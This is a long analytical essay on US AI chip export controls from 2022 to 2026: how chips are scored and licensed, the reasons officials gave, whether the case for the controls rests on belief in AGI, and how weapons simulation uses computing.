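# Whether the case for chip export controls depends on beliefs about artificial general intelligence

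## What chip export controls restrict, and what it means for them to depend on a belief

Chip export controls are government rules on which foreign buyers may have a country's most powerful computer chips. The best known are those of the United States, which since October 2022 has restricted sales of the processors that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI), and of the machines that make them, to China and a number of other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules, has justified the controls mainly by citing weapons, military modernisation and surveillance. Many people who argue for or against the controls are also concerned that AI may soon match or outdo people at nearly all intellectual work, and that the country with the most computing power will then hold an enormous advantage.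 If that belief is wrong or premature, part of the case for controls fails, and the question here is how large that part is.

### What an AI chip does

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with a user's input. Almost all of the computation is multiplication and addition on large grids of numbers. An ordinary computer's main processor can do this, but slowly, because it is designed to carry out varied instructions a few at a time. A graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed to draw video-game images, has thousands of simple arithmetic units that run in parallel. Nvidia, the Californian company that sells most AI chips, has added circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, with very fast memory next to them. Its H200, the chip at the centre of the recent argument over China, is essentially the 2022 H100 with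 more and faster memory.

To train a model, chips run text or other data through it, measure how far its prediction of the next piece is from the actual one, and adjust every weight to reduce the error. As a rule of thumb, this takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 100 billion weights and ten trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One H200 running at 40 per cent of its rated speed would take about 480 years to do this, and ten thousand would take two and a half weeks. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, have needed more chips than that for some time. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, Barath Harithas puts the number for GPT-4 at about 25,000 GPUs and reports expert estimates that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030.

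Inference runs the finished model to get answers or actions. It takes roughly two operations per weight per token, so a thousand-token reply from the same model would take one H200 about a fifth of a second at its rated arithmetic speed. In practice, memory is often the bottleneck, because the chip has to reread the weights for every step of the reply. Serving a hundred million users, or running software agents for hours on end, also ties up large numbers of chips, but they don't all have to be in one place. Training a frontier model requires a great many closely connected chips, while a buyer who already has a model and wants to run it for one purpose may get by with a few.

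Only a few companies can supply such chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and AMD, Google and others design the rest. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the leading designs. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of the fast memory. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. A leading factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and running it at a profit takes skill from decades of practice, which newcomers cannot buy. The printing machines are also hard to build. Less than 1 per cent of the light source's energy reaches the silicon, according to CSIS, and many people in the industry doubted for years that the method would work. In China, Huawei designs AI chips, and the manufacturer SMIC surprised experts in 2022 by producing a fairly advanced generation of chips on older machines, splitting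 each fine pattern into several coarser exposures.

Because American tools and software are used throughout this chain, the US government can also claim authority over chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export law covers certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology, so a shipment from Taiwan to Shenzhen can need permission from the Commerce Department.

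### Licences, and how the rules measure a chip

That permission is an export licence. A company that wants to ship a controlled item applies to BIS, which decides together with other agencies. The review policy depends on the item and its destination. Officials normally grant a licence under a presumption of approval and refuse it under a presumption of denial, while under case-by-case review they may do either. The October 2023 rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) set a presumption of denial for advanced chips bound for Macau or for countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and a presumption of approval for most other places where it required a licence. The requirement also depends on ownership. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) restates that a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third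 country needs a licence too.

To say which chips count as advanced, the rules use a score, total processing performance (TPP). It is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia rates the H200 at about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so:

TPP = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The H100 has the same TPP. Because the formula multiplies speed by bit length, a seller can't change the result by quoting another number format. The H200 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but the bit length is halved, so the TPP is still 15,800. Nvidia's data sheets also list a 16-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, but that figure assumes a shortcut for grids with many zeros, which the rules exclude. The main threshold for control is a TPP of 4,800, and the H200's is more than three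 times that.

A second threshold matters more for current policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips with a TPP under 21,000 from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. TPP doesn't account for memory, so the rule also caps memory speed. In addition, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, the buyer must screen its own remote customers, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. This last condition limits a country's share of the supply, but it would do little to keep chips from any one laboratory. It makes most sense if China's total computing power (compute) is what matters.

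Controls on chips take effect sooner than controls on the machines that make them, although the October 2022 rule contained both and people often speak of them as one policy. Withholding chips reduces the compute a country can use soon, while withholding machines reduces what its own factories can produce in later years, and so helps determine how long withholding chips will keep working. BIS has issued the two sets of controls as separate rules since 2023. In December 2024 it tightened the machine controls to impair China's ability to produce advanced chips for itself, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*. Because machine controls take years to have their full effect, the case for them depends more on what chips will be useful for by then.

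In December 2026, a seller may apply to ship H200-class chips to China with some prospect of approval, while stronger chips still face a presumption of denial. On 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended licensing to chip sales in five more countries and to data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for these data centres at the equivalent of roughly 760 H200s. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports approvals for nearly 900,000 AI chips in that period. Approved chips may not have shipped yet, and in July the head of BIS told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal", according to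 AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

### AGI, superintelligence and near-term uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people in nearly all such work. Near-term uses of chips are those that exist now or need only modest improvement, such as simulating weapons, identifying faces in camera footage, and finding flaws in software. Some hardly involve AI. When the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2023 why advanced chips matter for weapons, it listed exascale supercomputing, which physicists use for very large simulations, alongside AI.

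The boundary between near-term AI and AGI is already blurred. Frontier models in late 2026 outperform experts in parts of mathematics and programming but are still unreliable at much ordinary office work, and there is no generally accepted test for when such a mix of abilities amounts to AGI. Arguments for controls are easier to classify than models. An argument rests on near-term uses if it would still hold were AI to stop improving this month, or to improve only a little more. Otherwise, it rests on AGI or something beyond it. The classification can change over time. For example, an argument about AI agents that break into computer networks unaided depended on much more future progress in October 2022 than it does today.

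American official documents now use "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence, so the references to "Super Intelligence" chips and models in the November 2026 rule are not evidence that the government expects superintelligence. On 29 September, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to replace the older term with the new one. The existing legal definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, which would include a spam filter. The order keeps that definition, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* and Stanciuc (2026) also notes in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

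### Motive, sufficiency and strength

"Do chip controls depend on believing in AGI?" combines at least three questions, though people on both sides tend to answer it as one.

One concerns the motives of the officials who wrote the rules, and what they believed. The evidence is what they wrote and said, then and since, and observers read it differently. Morrison Foerster, a law firm with no obvious stake in forecasts about AGI, describes the controls since 2022 as part of an effort to limit Chinese companies' compute for frontier models, military and civilian. Harithas goes further, writing for CSIS that the controls are about AI, not semiconductors as such, and that they and domestic industrial policy together aim to propel the United States towards AGI.

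Another question is whether near-term uses alone would be enough to justify some controls, whatever policymakers in Washington had in mind. This standard is easy to meet, because "some controls" could mean only refusing to sell chips to a laboratory that designs nuclear warheads.

The remaining question is strength, meaning how strict and costly the controls can be on each ground. A reason that justifies banning sales to a list of military institutes, which costs chip companies little, may not justify banning sales to every buyer in China. The broader ban costs the companies a great deal, gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market, and affects hospitals and online shops as well as the military.

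A ban on wood stoves shows how the three differ. Suppose a town council's motive for the ban is worry about the climate. A resident who thinks the council is wrong about the climate could still believe that the harm smoke does to people's lungs is enough to justify a ban. But that harm might justify a ban only in the crowded valley in winter, and not on the farms above it.

A little notation makes the relation exact. Let *s* stand for how strict a control is, with zero meaning free sale. Let *N(s)* be the benefit from hindering near-term uses, *C(s)* the cost, *p* the probability that very powerful AI arrives while the control still matters, and *A(s)* the extra benefit of the control if it does. *A(s)* could be negative, for instance if controls made a race between the two countries more dangerous. On this simple reckoning a control is worth having when

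*N(s) + p × A(s) > C(s)*

The question of sufficiency is whether *N(s)* exceeds *C(s)* for some *s* above zero. The question of strength is which *s* gives the largest surplus, first with *p* set to zero and then with *p* set to whatever one believes. If the best *s* is the same both times, the belief makes no practical difference. If free sale is best at *p* = 0 and some control becomes worthwhile only at a higher *p*, the whole case depends on the belief. In intermediate cases, near-term uses justify some strictness, and the rest depends on the belief. The inequality does not include motive.

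A critic therefore cannot show that the controls are baseless just by showing that officials were chasing AGI and that AGI is hype, because *N(s)* alone might justify many of them. The official reasons concern weapons and surveillance, but this does not prove a defender's claim that the policy needs no view about AGI, since an official's reason can be true and still too weak to justify the rule.

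Motive is relevant to the argument in one way, because it affects what people count as success. Harithas, who sees AGI as the prize, concludes that China's total number of chips matters less than whether it can concentrate enough of them for at least one company to match the leading American laboratories. Someone worried about weapons simulation would ask whether a particular institute can get the far smaller number of chips it needs. That person could judge the same controls a failure in a year when Harithas judged them a success.

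## The reasons officials have given for the controls since 2022

Three weeks before BIS issued the first chip rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced a change in the aim of export controls (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). The United States had until then followed a "sliding scale", staying a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in certain key technologies. Sullivan told a technology summit that this no longer suited the times, and that America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

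Under the sliding scale, a company could sell a chip to China once American buyers had something two generations better. If the aim is the largest possible lead, every sale that strengthens the buyer works against that aim, whatever the buyer does with the chip. Sullivan argued that computing drives scientific discovery, economic growth and military modernisation, and that a competitor he did not name was ready to spend almost without limit to overtake the United States. He listed AI among several computing technologies, including microelectronics and quantum information, and did not mention AGI. Two weeks later Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that Sullivan ran, used Sullivan's speech as the starting point for explaining the strategy at a Brookings (2022) event.

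The argument that chips are foundational doesn't depend on a belief in AGI. But it would apply to almost any input that many industries share, and officials can't use it to work out how much a larger lead is worth.

### October 2022: weapons, armed forces and surveillance

The rule of 7 October 2022 created two categories of controlled goods, 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Anyone sending either to China needed a licence, and applications normally faced a presumption of denial. BIS also restricted goods for Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip factories, limited the help Americans could give those factories, and tightened the rules for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, the US government's export blacklist.

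The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) gave much more specific reasons than Sullivan. It wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and to improve autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It added that China was using them for calculations in designing and testing nuclear weapons, hypersonic weapons and other missiles, and was using AI surveillance tools to monitor and track its citizens without regard for human rights. Some of the evidence was years old by then. Four of the 28 organisations had been on the blacklist since 2015, because the US government believed that supercomputers they were involved with were used for work on nuclear explosives.

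BIS did not include codebreaking in this list, although defenders of the controls often mention it. The closest items are signals intelligence, which means intercepting communications and other electronic signals, and "advanced intelligence collection and analysis". BIS may have had codebreaking in mind, since an agency that intercepts messages usually wants to decrypt them too. BIS also did not mention AGI. Its only remark about the future of AI was that China had announced its intention to lead the world in the field by 2030. Otherwise, it described AI as something that Chinese soldiers and police already had.

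Although those harms come from particular users, BIS chose to control sales to the whole country. It cited "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian research and industry and the armed forces. Earlier rules had generally applied only when an American knew that their work was contributing to a forbidden use, and BIS argued that fusion makes such uses harder to detect. This argument concerns how well an exporter can see what happens to a product, so its strength does not depend on further progress in AI.

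The technical limits in the rule point more strongly towards AI than the text does. BIS set the threshold so that it just caught Nvidia's A100, the standard chip for training AI models at the time. The A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, slightly above the limit of 4,800. Physicists who simulate explosions generally want 64-bit numbers, for which the A100 scores only 19.5 × 64 = 1,248. BIS had a separate control for supercomputers used in simulation, which applied to machines capable of 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second. The original chip limit also required a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Engineers need fast connections to train one large model on thousands of chips, though supercomputers need them too. But someone worried only about nuclear weapons would hardly have chosen a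 limit that the A100 reached through its 16-bit arithmetic.

Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, has described NSC officials who took scaling laws seriously. According to these laws, which AI researchers described around 2020, a language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as its makers use more compute. In the best-known version, the error is proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is compute, so ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11 per cent. An official who trusted this relationship in the autumn of 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, had reason to expect that whoever had the most chips would have the best models.

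Miller's account fits the 16-bit threshold well and makes it hard to believe that AI was a pretext for a policy about supercomputers. But it doesn't show that officials were planning for AGI. A scaling law predicts how well a model will predict text, not what else the model will be able to do. Someone could accept the law and expect better software for translation, targeting and surveillance without having any opinion about AGI.

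### 2023 and 2024: the model becomes the concern

Nvidia soon had a version of the A100 for China with a slower connection, the A800, and later did the same with the H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), released on 17 October, dropped the test of connection speed, so both versions needed a licence. It added a measure of performance per square millimetre of silicon, to stop sellers from getting round the limit with many small chips. It also extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries, partly because chips were reaching China through third parties. On the same day, the bureau put two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, on the Entity List. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that factories anywhere that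 use American technology to make chips for these companies would need a licence to deliver them.

In 2023, BIS repeated most of the military uses it had named a year earlier and mentioned facial recognition among the human rights concerns. It also raised a new concern in a request for comments, asking how it should deal with foreign customers who rent American chips through the cloud to develop large "dual-use" foundation models, meaning general-purpose models with both civilian and military applications. In 2022 it had worried about missiles, radar and cameras that AI might improve. Now it was worried about the general-purpose models themselves, which it suggested identifying by their size and the compute used in training. That December the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip to fall just below the control threshold and it still enabled China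 to do AI, she would control it the next day. She did not distinguish between military and other AI.

This concern can still apply to near-term uses, because a general model can write malicious code or sort intelligence reports. But it relies more on forecasts. Officials can find out today how much compute nuclear simulation takes, but they need some view of where AI is going to cite "capabilities of concern" in models that nobody has built yet.

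On 2 October 2024, BIS let data centres in certain countries apply for advance approval, so that American companies could ship to them without a licence each time. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* lists high standards of physical security and cybersecurity wherever advanced AI systems run among the stated aims. In December, BIS restricted the fast memory that AI chips need, along with the tighter controls on chipmaking machines. It again cited advanced weapons and AI with military applications.

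### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, was the broadest of all the chip rules. It extended the licence requirement to the whole world and sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely. China and other countries under an arms embargo remained cut off. The other countries, about 120 of them, faced limits. Most could import a total of 790 million TPP each through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, with further allowances for approved companies.

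The rule also required a licence to export the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless its maker had published the weights. BIS added this requirement because weights are just numbers, which a thief can copy in hours, and a country that obtains a frontier model's weights no longer has to train its own. The threshold is about 17 times the number of operations needed to train the 100-billion-weight model in the earlier example. Few, if any, models then in use had reached it, so BIS wrote this requirement mostly for future models.

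According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, BIS wanted to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors while giving countries that accepted its security conditions access to the best American models and the chips needed to train them. The White House named weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance as the dangers. Of these, only cyber operations were clearly new to the harms officials had cited in 2022. But the restrictions went much further than those of 2022, applying even to friendly countries such as Poland, Switzerland and Israel, which were not suspected of using Nvidia chips to build nuclear weapons.

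Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, read the rule as a set of bets. One was that more compute would keep producing better models, so whoever controlled where the chips went would control who could build the best models. The other was a bet on AGI, because a lead of a few years matters far more if the leader achieves something decisive in that time. The rule itself is good evidence that officials made the first bet. BIS measured countries' chip allocations in TPP and models in training operations, which would make little sense if it expected compute to matter less and less.

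The evidence for a bet on AGI is weaker, since Farrell has to infer it from how much the government was willing to ask of friendly countries. In the notation of the previous section, an official who chooses a strictness *s* believes that *N(s) + p × A(s)* exceeds *C(s)*, but the choice doesn't show how much of the left-hand side the official attributes to each term. An official who was very worried about cyberattacks and diversion to China, and gave no thought to AGI, could choose the same rule as one who was mildly worried about both and had a high *p*. So could an official who wanted the world's largest data centres on American soil for ordinary economic reasons.

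Companies never had to comply with most of the rule because on 13 May 2025, two days before they would have had to, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials to ignore it, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports. BIS said that the rule burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries that it had placed in a second tier. Both reasons concern the cost, *C(s)*, and neither answers the argument about dangerous models. On the same day, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips might violate American export controls.

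A narrower rule from the last days of the Biden administration survived. It requires chip factories to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless the designer or the packaging company can show otherwise. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it after chips that TSMC had made for another customer were found in a Huawei processor. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) only gave designers until the end of 2026 to apply for approved status.

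### Selling to China in order to stay ahead

The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the controls on chips for China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, a weaker chip designed to stay within the 2023 limits, would now need a licence, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July it said it would grant those licences. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, argued that the United States should sell China enough chips to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while holding back the best ones. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds.

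The rule of 15 January 2026 put this into effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified it by the need to maintain America's "technological superiority" and secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. Its statement of reasons does not mention nuclear weapons, missiles or surveillance. Existing bans on sales to military users still apply, even to approved shipments, but preventing those uses is no longer the rule's purpose.

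Sullivan had also spoken of leadership, but the two positions are nearly opposite in substance. BIS wrote that the conditions on H200 sales should keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding "the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". Any US lead would meet that standard. It is looser than even the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned, under which the United States aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead.

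BIS also did not explain how selling China more compute protects American leadership in AI. Lutnick's argument about dependence supplies that explanation. It concerns markets and software habits and contains no forecast of AGI, but a forecast could be a reason to reject it. If very powerful AI were a few years away, what Chinese laboratories did with the chips in those years would probably matter more than which company's software their engineers preferred in 2035.

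Revenue was also a motive, though the rule does not list it among its reasons. The easier review applies only to chips exported from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States on their way to China. The government collects its 25 per cent when they enter the United States, through a tariff the president had imposed the day before.

### November 2026: renting chips and "Super Intelligence"

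These rules all had a gap because they applied to moving chips but not to using them remotely. BIS had advised companies in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as lawyers at Wiley explain in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy the chips in Shanghai could therefore rent them in Malaysia.

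The rule that took effect on 19 November narrows the gap by controlling the chips on their way to the data centre. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. According to Morrison Foerster, facilities that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work across several buildings. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

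The Bureau of Industry and Security stated in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule's purpose is to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions. This reason is only as good as the reasons for the restrictions on shipping, which the press release does not restate beyond a reference to threats to national security. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, relates the rule to growing concern about hacking and bioweapon design, but that is a reporter's interpretation. According to the sentence Johnson quotes from the rule, the restrictions should make it harder for companies from countries of concern to use American "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors" to train "advanced SI models".

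"Super Intelligence" here is only the government's new name for AI, as the previous section explained. The goods in the rule show this, since most are in categories 3A090 and 4A090, which BIS created in October 2022 under the name of advanced computing. In January 2026, before the president's order on the name, the bureau still called such products "AI commodities".

Officials also use the new name in speech. When a reporter asked on 13 November whether AI might have caused a nationwide halt to flights, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, reminded the reporter that "we call it 'SI' around here". Hendrix (2026) recounts the exchange in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc, but that period ran until 28 November, after the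 chip rule took effect.

In early December, Trump called the new term more accurate because the technology is "not artificial, it's super". He added that it might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be careful with it, as quoted by Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. This is an opinion about how powerful AI is, but he was talking about technology that agencies already use, and he gave the opinion as a reason for the name. Read with "AI" in place of the new term, the sentence in the chip rule continues the concern with general models that BIS first expressed in 2023.

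The evidence about why the rule came out when it did is better. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, which possibly sent some of the chips on to China. Before the rule came out, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that it could help the department push back against its critics. BIS also stated in its press release that the Treasury and the NSC had written the rule and directed its release, an odd statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. The loophole is still real, but this evidence means that the rule's timing owed more to a scandal than to any new forecast about AI.

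### What officials believed

Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, is the clearest example of an official who took AGI seriously. In a 2020 paper on the "AI triad" of algorithms, data and compute, written at Georgetown University, he argued that the importance of each should guide policy, and that export controls on chip technology make more sense the more compute matters. In March 2025, after leaving government, he told Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* that he didn't love the term AGI but expected systems that would fit it within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's presidency. He thought they would bring large economic, military and intelligence advantages, and that the United States therefore had to stay in the lead.

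So at least one person close to the policy held the belief at issue. But Buchanan gave the interview more than two years after the October 2022 rule, and many people shortened their forecasts in those years, so it is limited evidence of the thinking behind that rule. His 2020 argument assumes only that compute is important. The interview is better evidence of the thinking behind the Diffusion Rule, which BIS had issued less than two months earlier.

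Sullivan's views are less clear. In a speech in April 2023, he described the chip controls as narrow measures based on straightforward national security concerns and rejected the Chinese description of them as a technology blockade. He was denying that the controls were economic containment, and he did not address AGI. Since leaving office, he has said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that a carefully managed competition with China could withstand even "the advent of very powerful artificial intelligence". He evidently considers such AI a real prospect now, but neither statement shows whether he did when he asked for the largest possible lead in September 2022.

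Scepticism about AGI was easier to find in the next administration. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had turned out wrong, and that the leading models were becoming closer in ability instead of one pulling ahead. He was also a prominent supporter of selling American chips more widely. One would expect him to hold both views if belief in AGI affects how strict people want controls to be, but this doesn't show that one led to the other. Sacks also had commercial and diplomatic reasons for selling chips, and would probably have given those first.

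### What a legal justification can show

BIS issues these rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In that law Congress told the government to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential to the detriment of American security, and also declared that national security requires leadership in science and technology. The reasons given in 2022 closely follow the military language, and those given in January 2026 follow the language about leadership. An official who feared Chinese AGI could have used either justification without mentioning AGI, and would have had good reasons not to mention it. Most readers in October 2022 would have considered it science fiction. Military reasons were also easier to defend abroad. China challenged the controls that December at the World Trade Organization, whose agreements make an exception for essential security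 interests but not for staying ahead in a promising technology.

The absence of AGI from the rule is therefore weak evidence about whether officials were worried about it. If, for illustration, worried officials would have left it out 95 times in 100 and unworried officials 99 times in 100, its absence multiplies the odds that they were worried by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, so the odds barely change. The choice of a 16-bit threshold or a limit of 10²⁶ operations is stronger evidence of officials' aims, because officials with different aims would have chosen differently.

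Publishing a reason for the controls constrains the government somewhat. Companies can cite the reason when they apply for licences, members of Congress can ask whether a sale is consistent with it, and a later administration that wants to change course has to write a new one, as BIS did in January 2026. Courts add little constraint, because the 2018 act exempts the rules from the usual requirement to consult the public first and from most of the ordinary judicial review of an agency's reasoning. Officials therefore did not have to prove in court that the A100 chip matters for hypersonic missiles.

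An official justification cannot show which of several reasons was decisive. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy all take part in export control decisions, and the NSC coordinates them. An Energy Department physicist may have supported the October 2022 rule because of nuclear simulation, a diplomat because of the camps in Xinjiang, and someone on Sullivan's staff because of scaling laws, and all three could have signed the same text. To learn whether the rule depended on a belief about AGI, one would have to know whether the government would still have issued it, with the same limits and for the whole of China, without the support of the person concerned about scaling laws.

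## Weapons simulation and codebreaking

Governments used electronic computers for codebreaking and weapons research almost as soon as they had them. British codebreakers used the Colossus machines to read German high-command messages from 1944, and the first large problem that American engineers ran on ENIAC, in late 1945, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Neither use requires AI, so if either is enough to justify the chip controls, the dispute about AGI hardly matters. These two uses are therefore a good place to start estimating *N(s)*, the benefit from hindering near-term uses.

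### What weapons designers compute

In a modern nuclear warhead, chemical explosives squeeze a shell of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. Radiation from this first explosion then compresses a second stage, where fusion takes place. To simulate this, physicists divide the weapon into a grid of small cells and store the density, temperature, velocity and other properties of each. The program calculates how much material, heat and radiation each cell passes to its neighbours in a short time step, updates every cell, and repeats.

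The computation required rises steeply with detail. Halving the width of the cells in a three-dimensional grid multiplies their number by eight. The time step has to halve too, because the usual methods become unstable if a pressure wave can cross more than one cell in a step, so the total computation grows 16-fold. For decades designers avoided most of this computation by treating the weapon as symmetrical and working in one or two dimensions.

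Suppose a simulation has a billion cells and 100,000 time steps, and needs 10,000 operations per cell per step, for a total of 10¹⁸ operations. An H200 can do 34 trillion 64-bit operations a second with its ordinary circuits, but simulation programs often reach only about a tenth of a chip's rated speed. At that rate, one H200 would take about three and a half days. If each cell stored 100 values, the simulation wouldn't fit in one H200's memory, but it would fit in a server with eight H200s, which would finish in about ten hours. The AI training run in the first section's example takes six million times as many operations as this simulation. With cells a tenth as wide, the simulation would need 10²² operations and 800 terabytes of memory, which would occupy about 5,700 H200s for six days.

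Designing a warhead that works takes much less computing than this. The warheads in the American arsenal come from designs of the 1970s and 1980s, when a leading machine was the Cray-1, with a peak of 160 million operations a second. One H200 is about 200,000 times as fast, and a good laptop a few thousand times as fast. But designers then could also run nuclear tests. The United States carried out 1,054, the last in 1992, and China 45, the last in 1996. Since then both have relied on simulation and small experiments to judge whether ageing or modified warheads would still work. Three dimensions matter in these simulations because a crack or a corroded part isn't symmetrical. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory's El Capitan, built mainly for this work and opened in late 2024, has a peak of about 2.8 quintillion 64-bit operations a second. With only 45 tests, China has more to learn from simulation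 than the United States does, but it also has less test data to check its programs against, which chips can't supply.

Hypersonic weapons fly and manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound. The air around the nose becomes hot enough to break molecules apart, and the flow along the skin can change from smooth to turbulent, which greatly increases the heating. Engineers usually represent turbulence by its average effects, which a small cluster can compute in hours or days. The work needed to compute every eddy grows roughly as the cube of the Reynolds number, a measure of how prone a flow is to turbulence, so multiplying that number by ten multiplies the work by a thousand. No existing machine can do this for a whole vehicle in flight, and engineers also depend on wind tunnels and flight tests. China paraded a hypersonic missile, the DF-17, in October 2019, three years before the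 first chip rule.

### Why AI chips are an odd fit

A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant digits and a 16-bit number about three. In the common 16-bit format, the next number after 2,048 is 2,050. A program that starts at 2,048 and adds 1 a thousand times still ends at 2,048, because the computer rounds every sum back down. Weapons codes add small changes to large quantities over many thousands of steps, so such rounding errors can ruin the result. AI training tolerates them much better, since each adjustment to the model's weights is only a noisy estimate.

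Nvidia has accordingly devoted more and more of its silicon to low-precision arithmetic. Its B300, from 2025, does only about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations a second, against the H200's 34 trillion, which makes it the worse chip for simulations limited by arithmetic. But the B300's TPP is far above 21,000, so applications to ship it to China still face a presumption of denial, while those for the H200 may succeed.

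In practice the gap is smaller. Many simulation programs spend most of their time waiting for memory, and the B300's memory is faster than the H200's. A program that does one operation for every 64-bit number it reads couldn't use more than a trillion operations a second on a B300. Programmers can also assemble an accurate 64-bit product from several low-precision ones, though this suits large matrices better than the irregular grids in weapons codes. Physicists can also train a neural network on the results of detailed simulations to get quick approximate answers about new designs. AI chips are therefore useful to a weapons laboratory, but TPP is a poor measure of their usefulness there.

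Since 2006 the American limits for ordinary high-performance computers have counted only arithmetic of 64 bits or more. The supercomputer control of October 2022, which has a 64-bit limit, also fits this use better than the chip threshold does. About 1,500 H200s would reach that limit, if their speed includes the matrix circuits that double the chip's 64-bit performance. According to Berkeley Lab's summary for its staff, the rule also has an alternative limit of 200 quadrillion operations a second at 32 bits, and it covers only machines that fit within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly a hall 20 metres square with a three-metre ceiling.

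### Supercomputer controls before 2015

In the mid-1960s the United States held back large Control Data computers that France's atomic energy commission wanted for work on the hydrogen bomb. France still tested one in August 1968. In 1977 the Carter administration refused to let Control Data sell a Cyber 76 to the Soviet weather service because it feared the Soviet military would use it. India wanted a Cray to forecast the monsoon but got a weaker model than it had asked for, and in 1988 it set up its own supercomputer programme.

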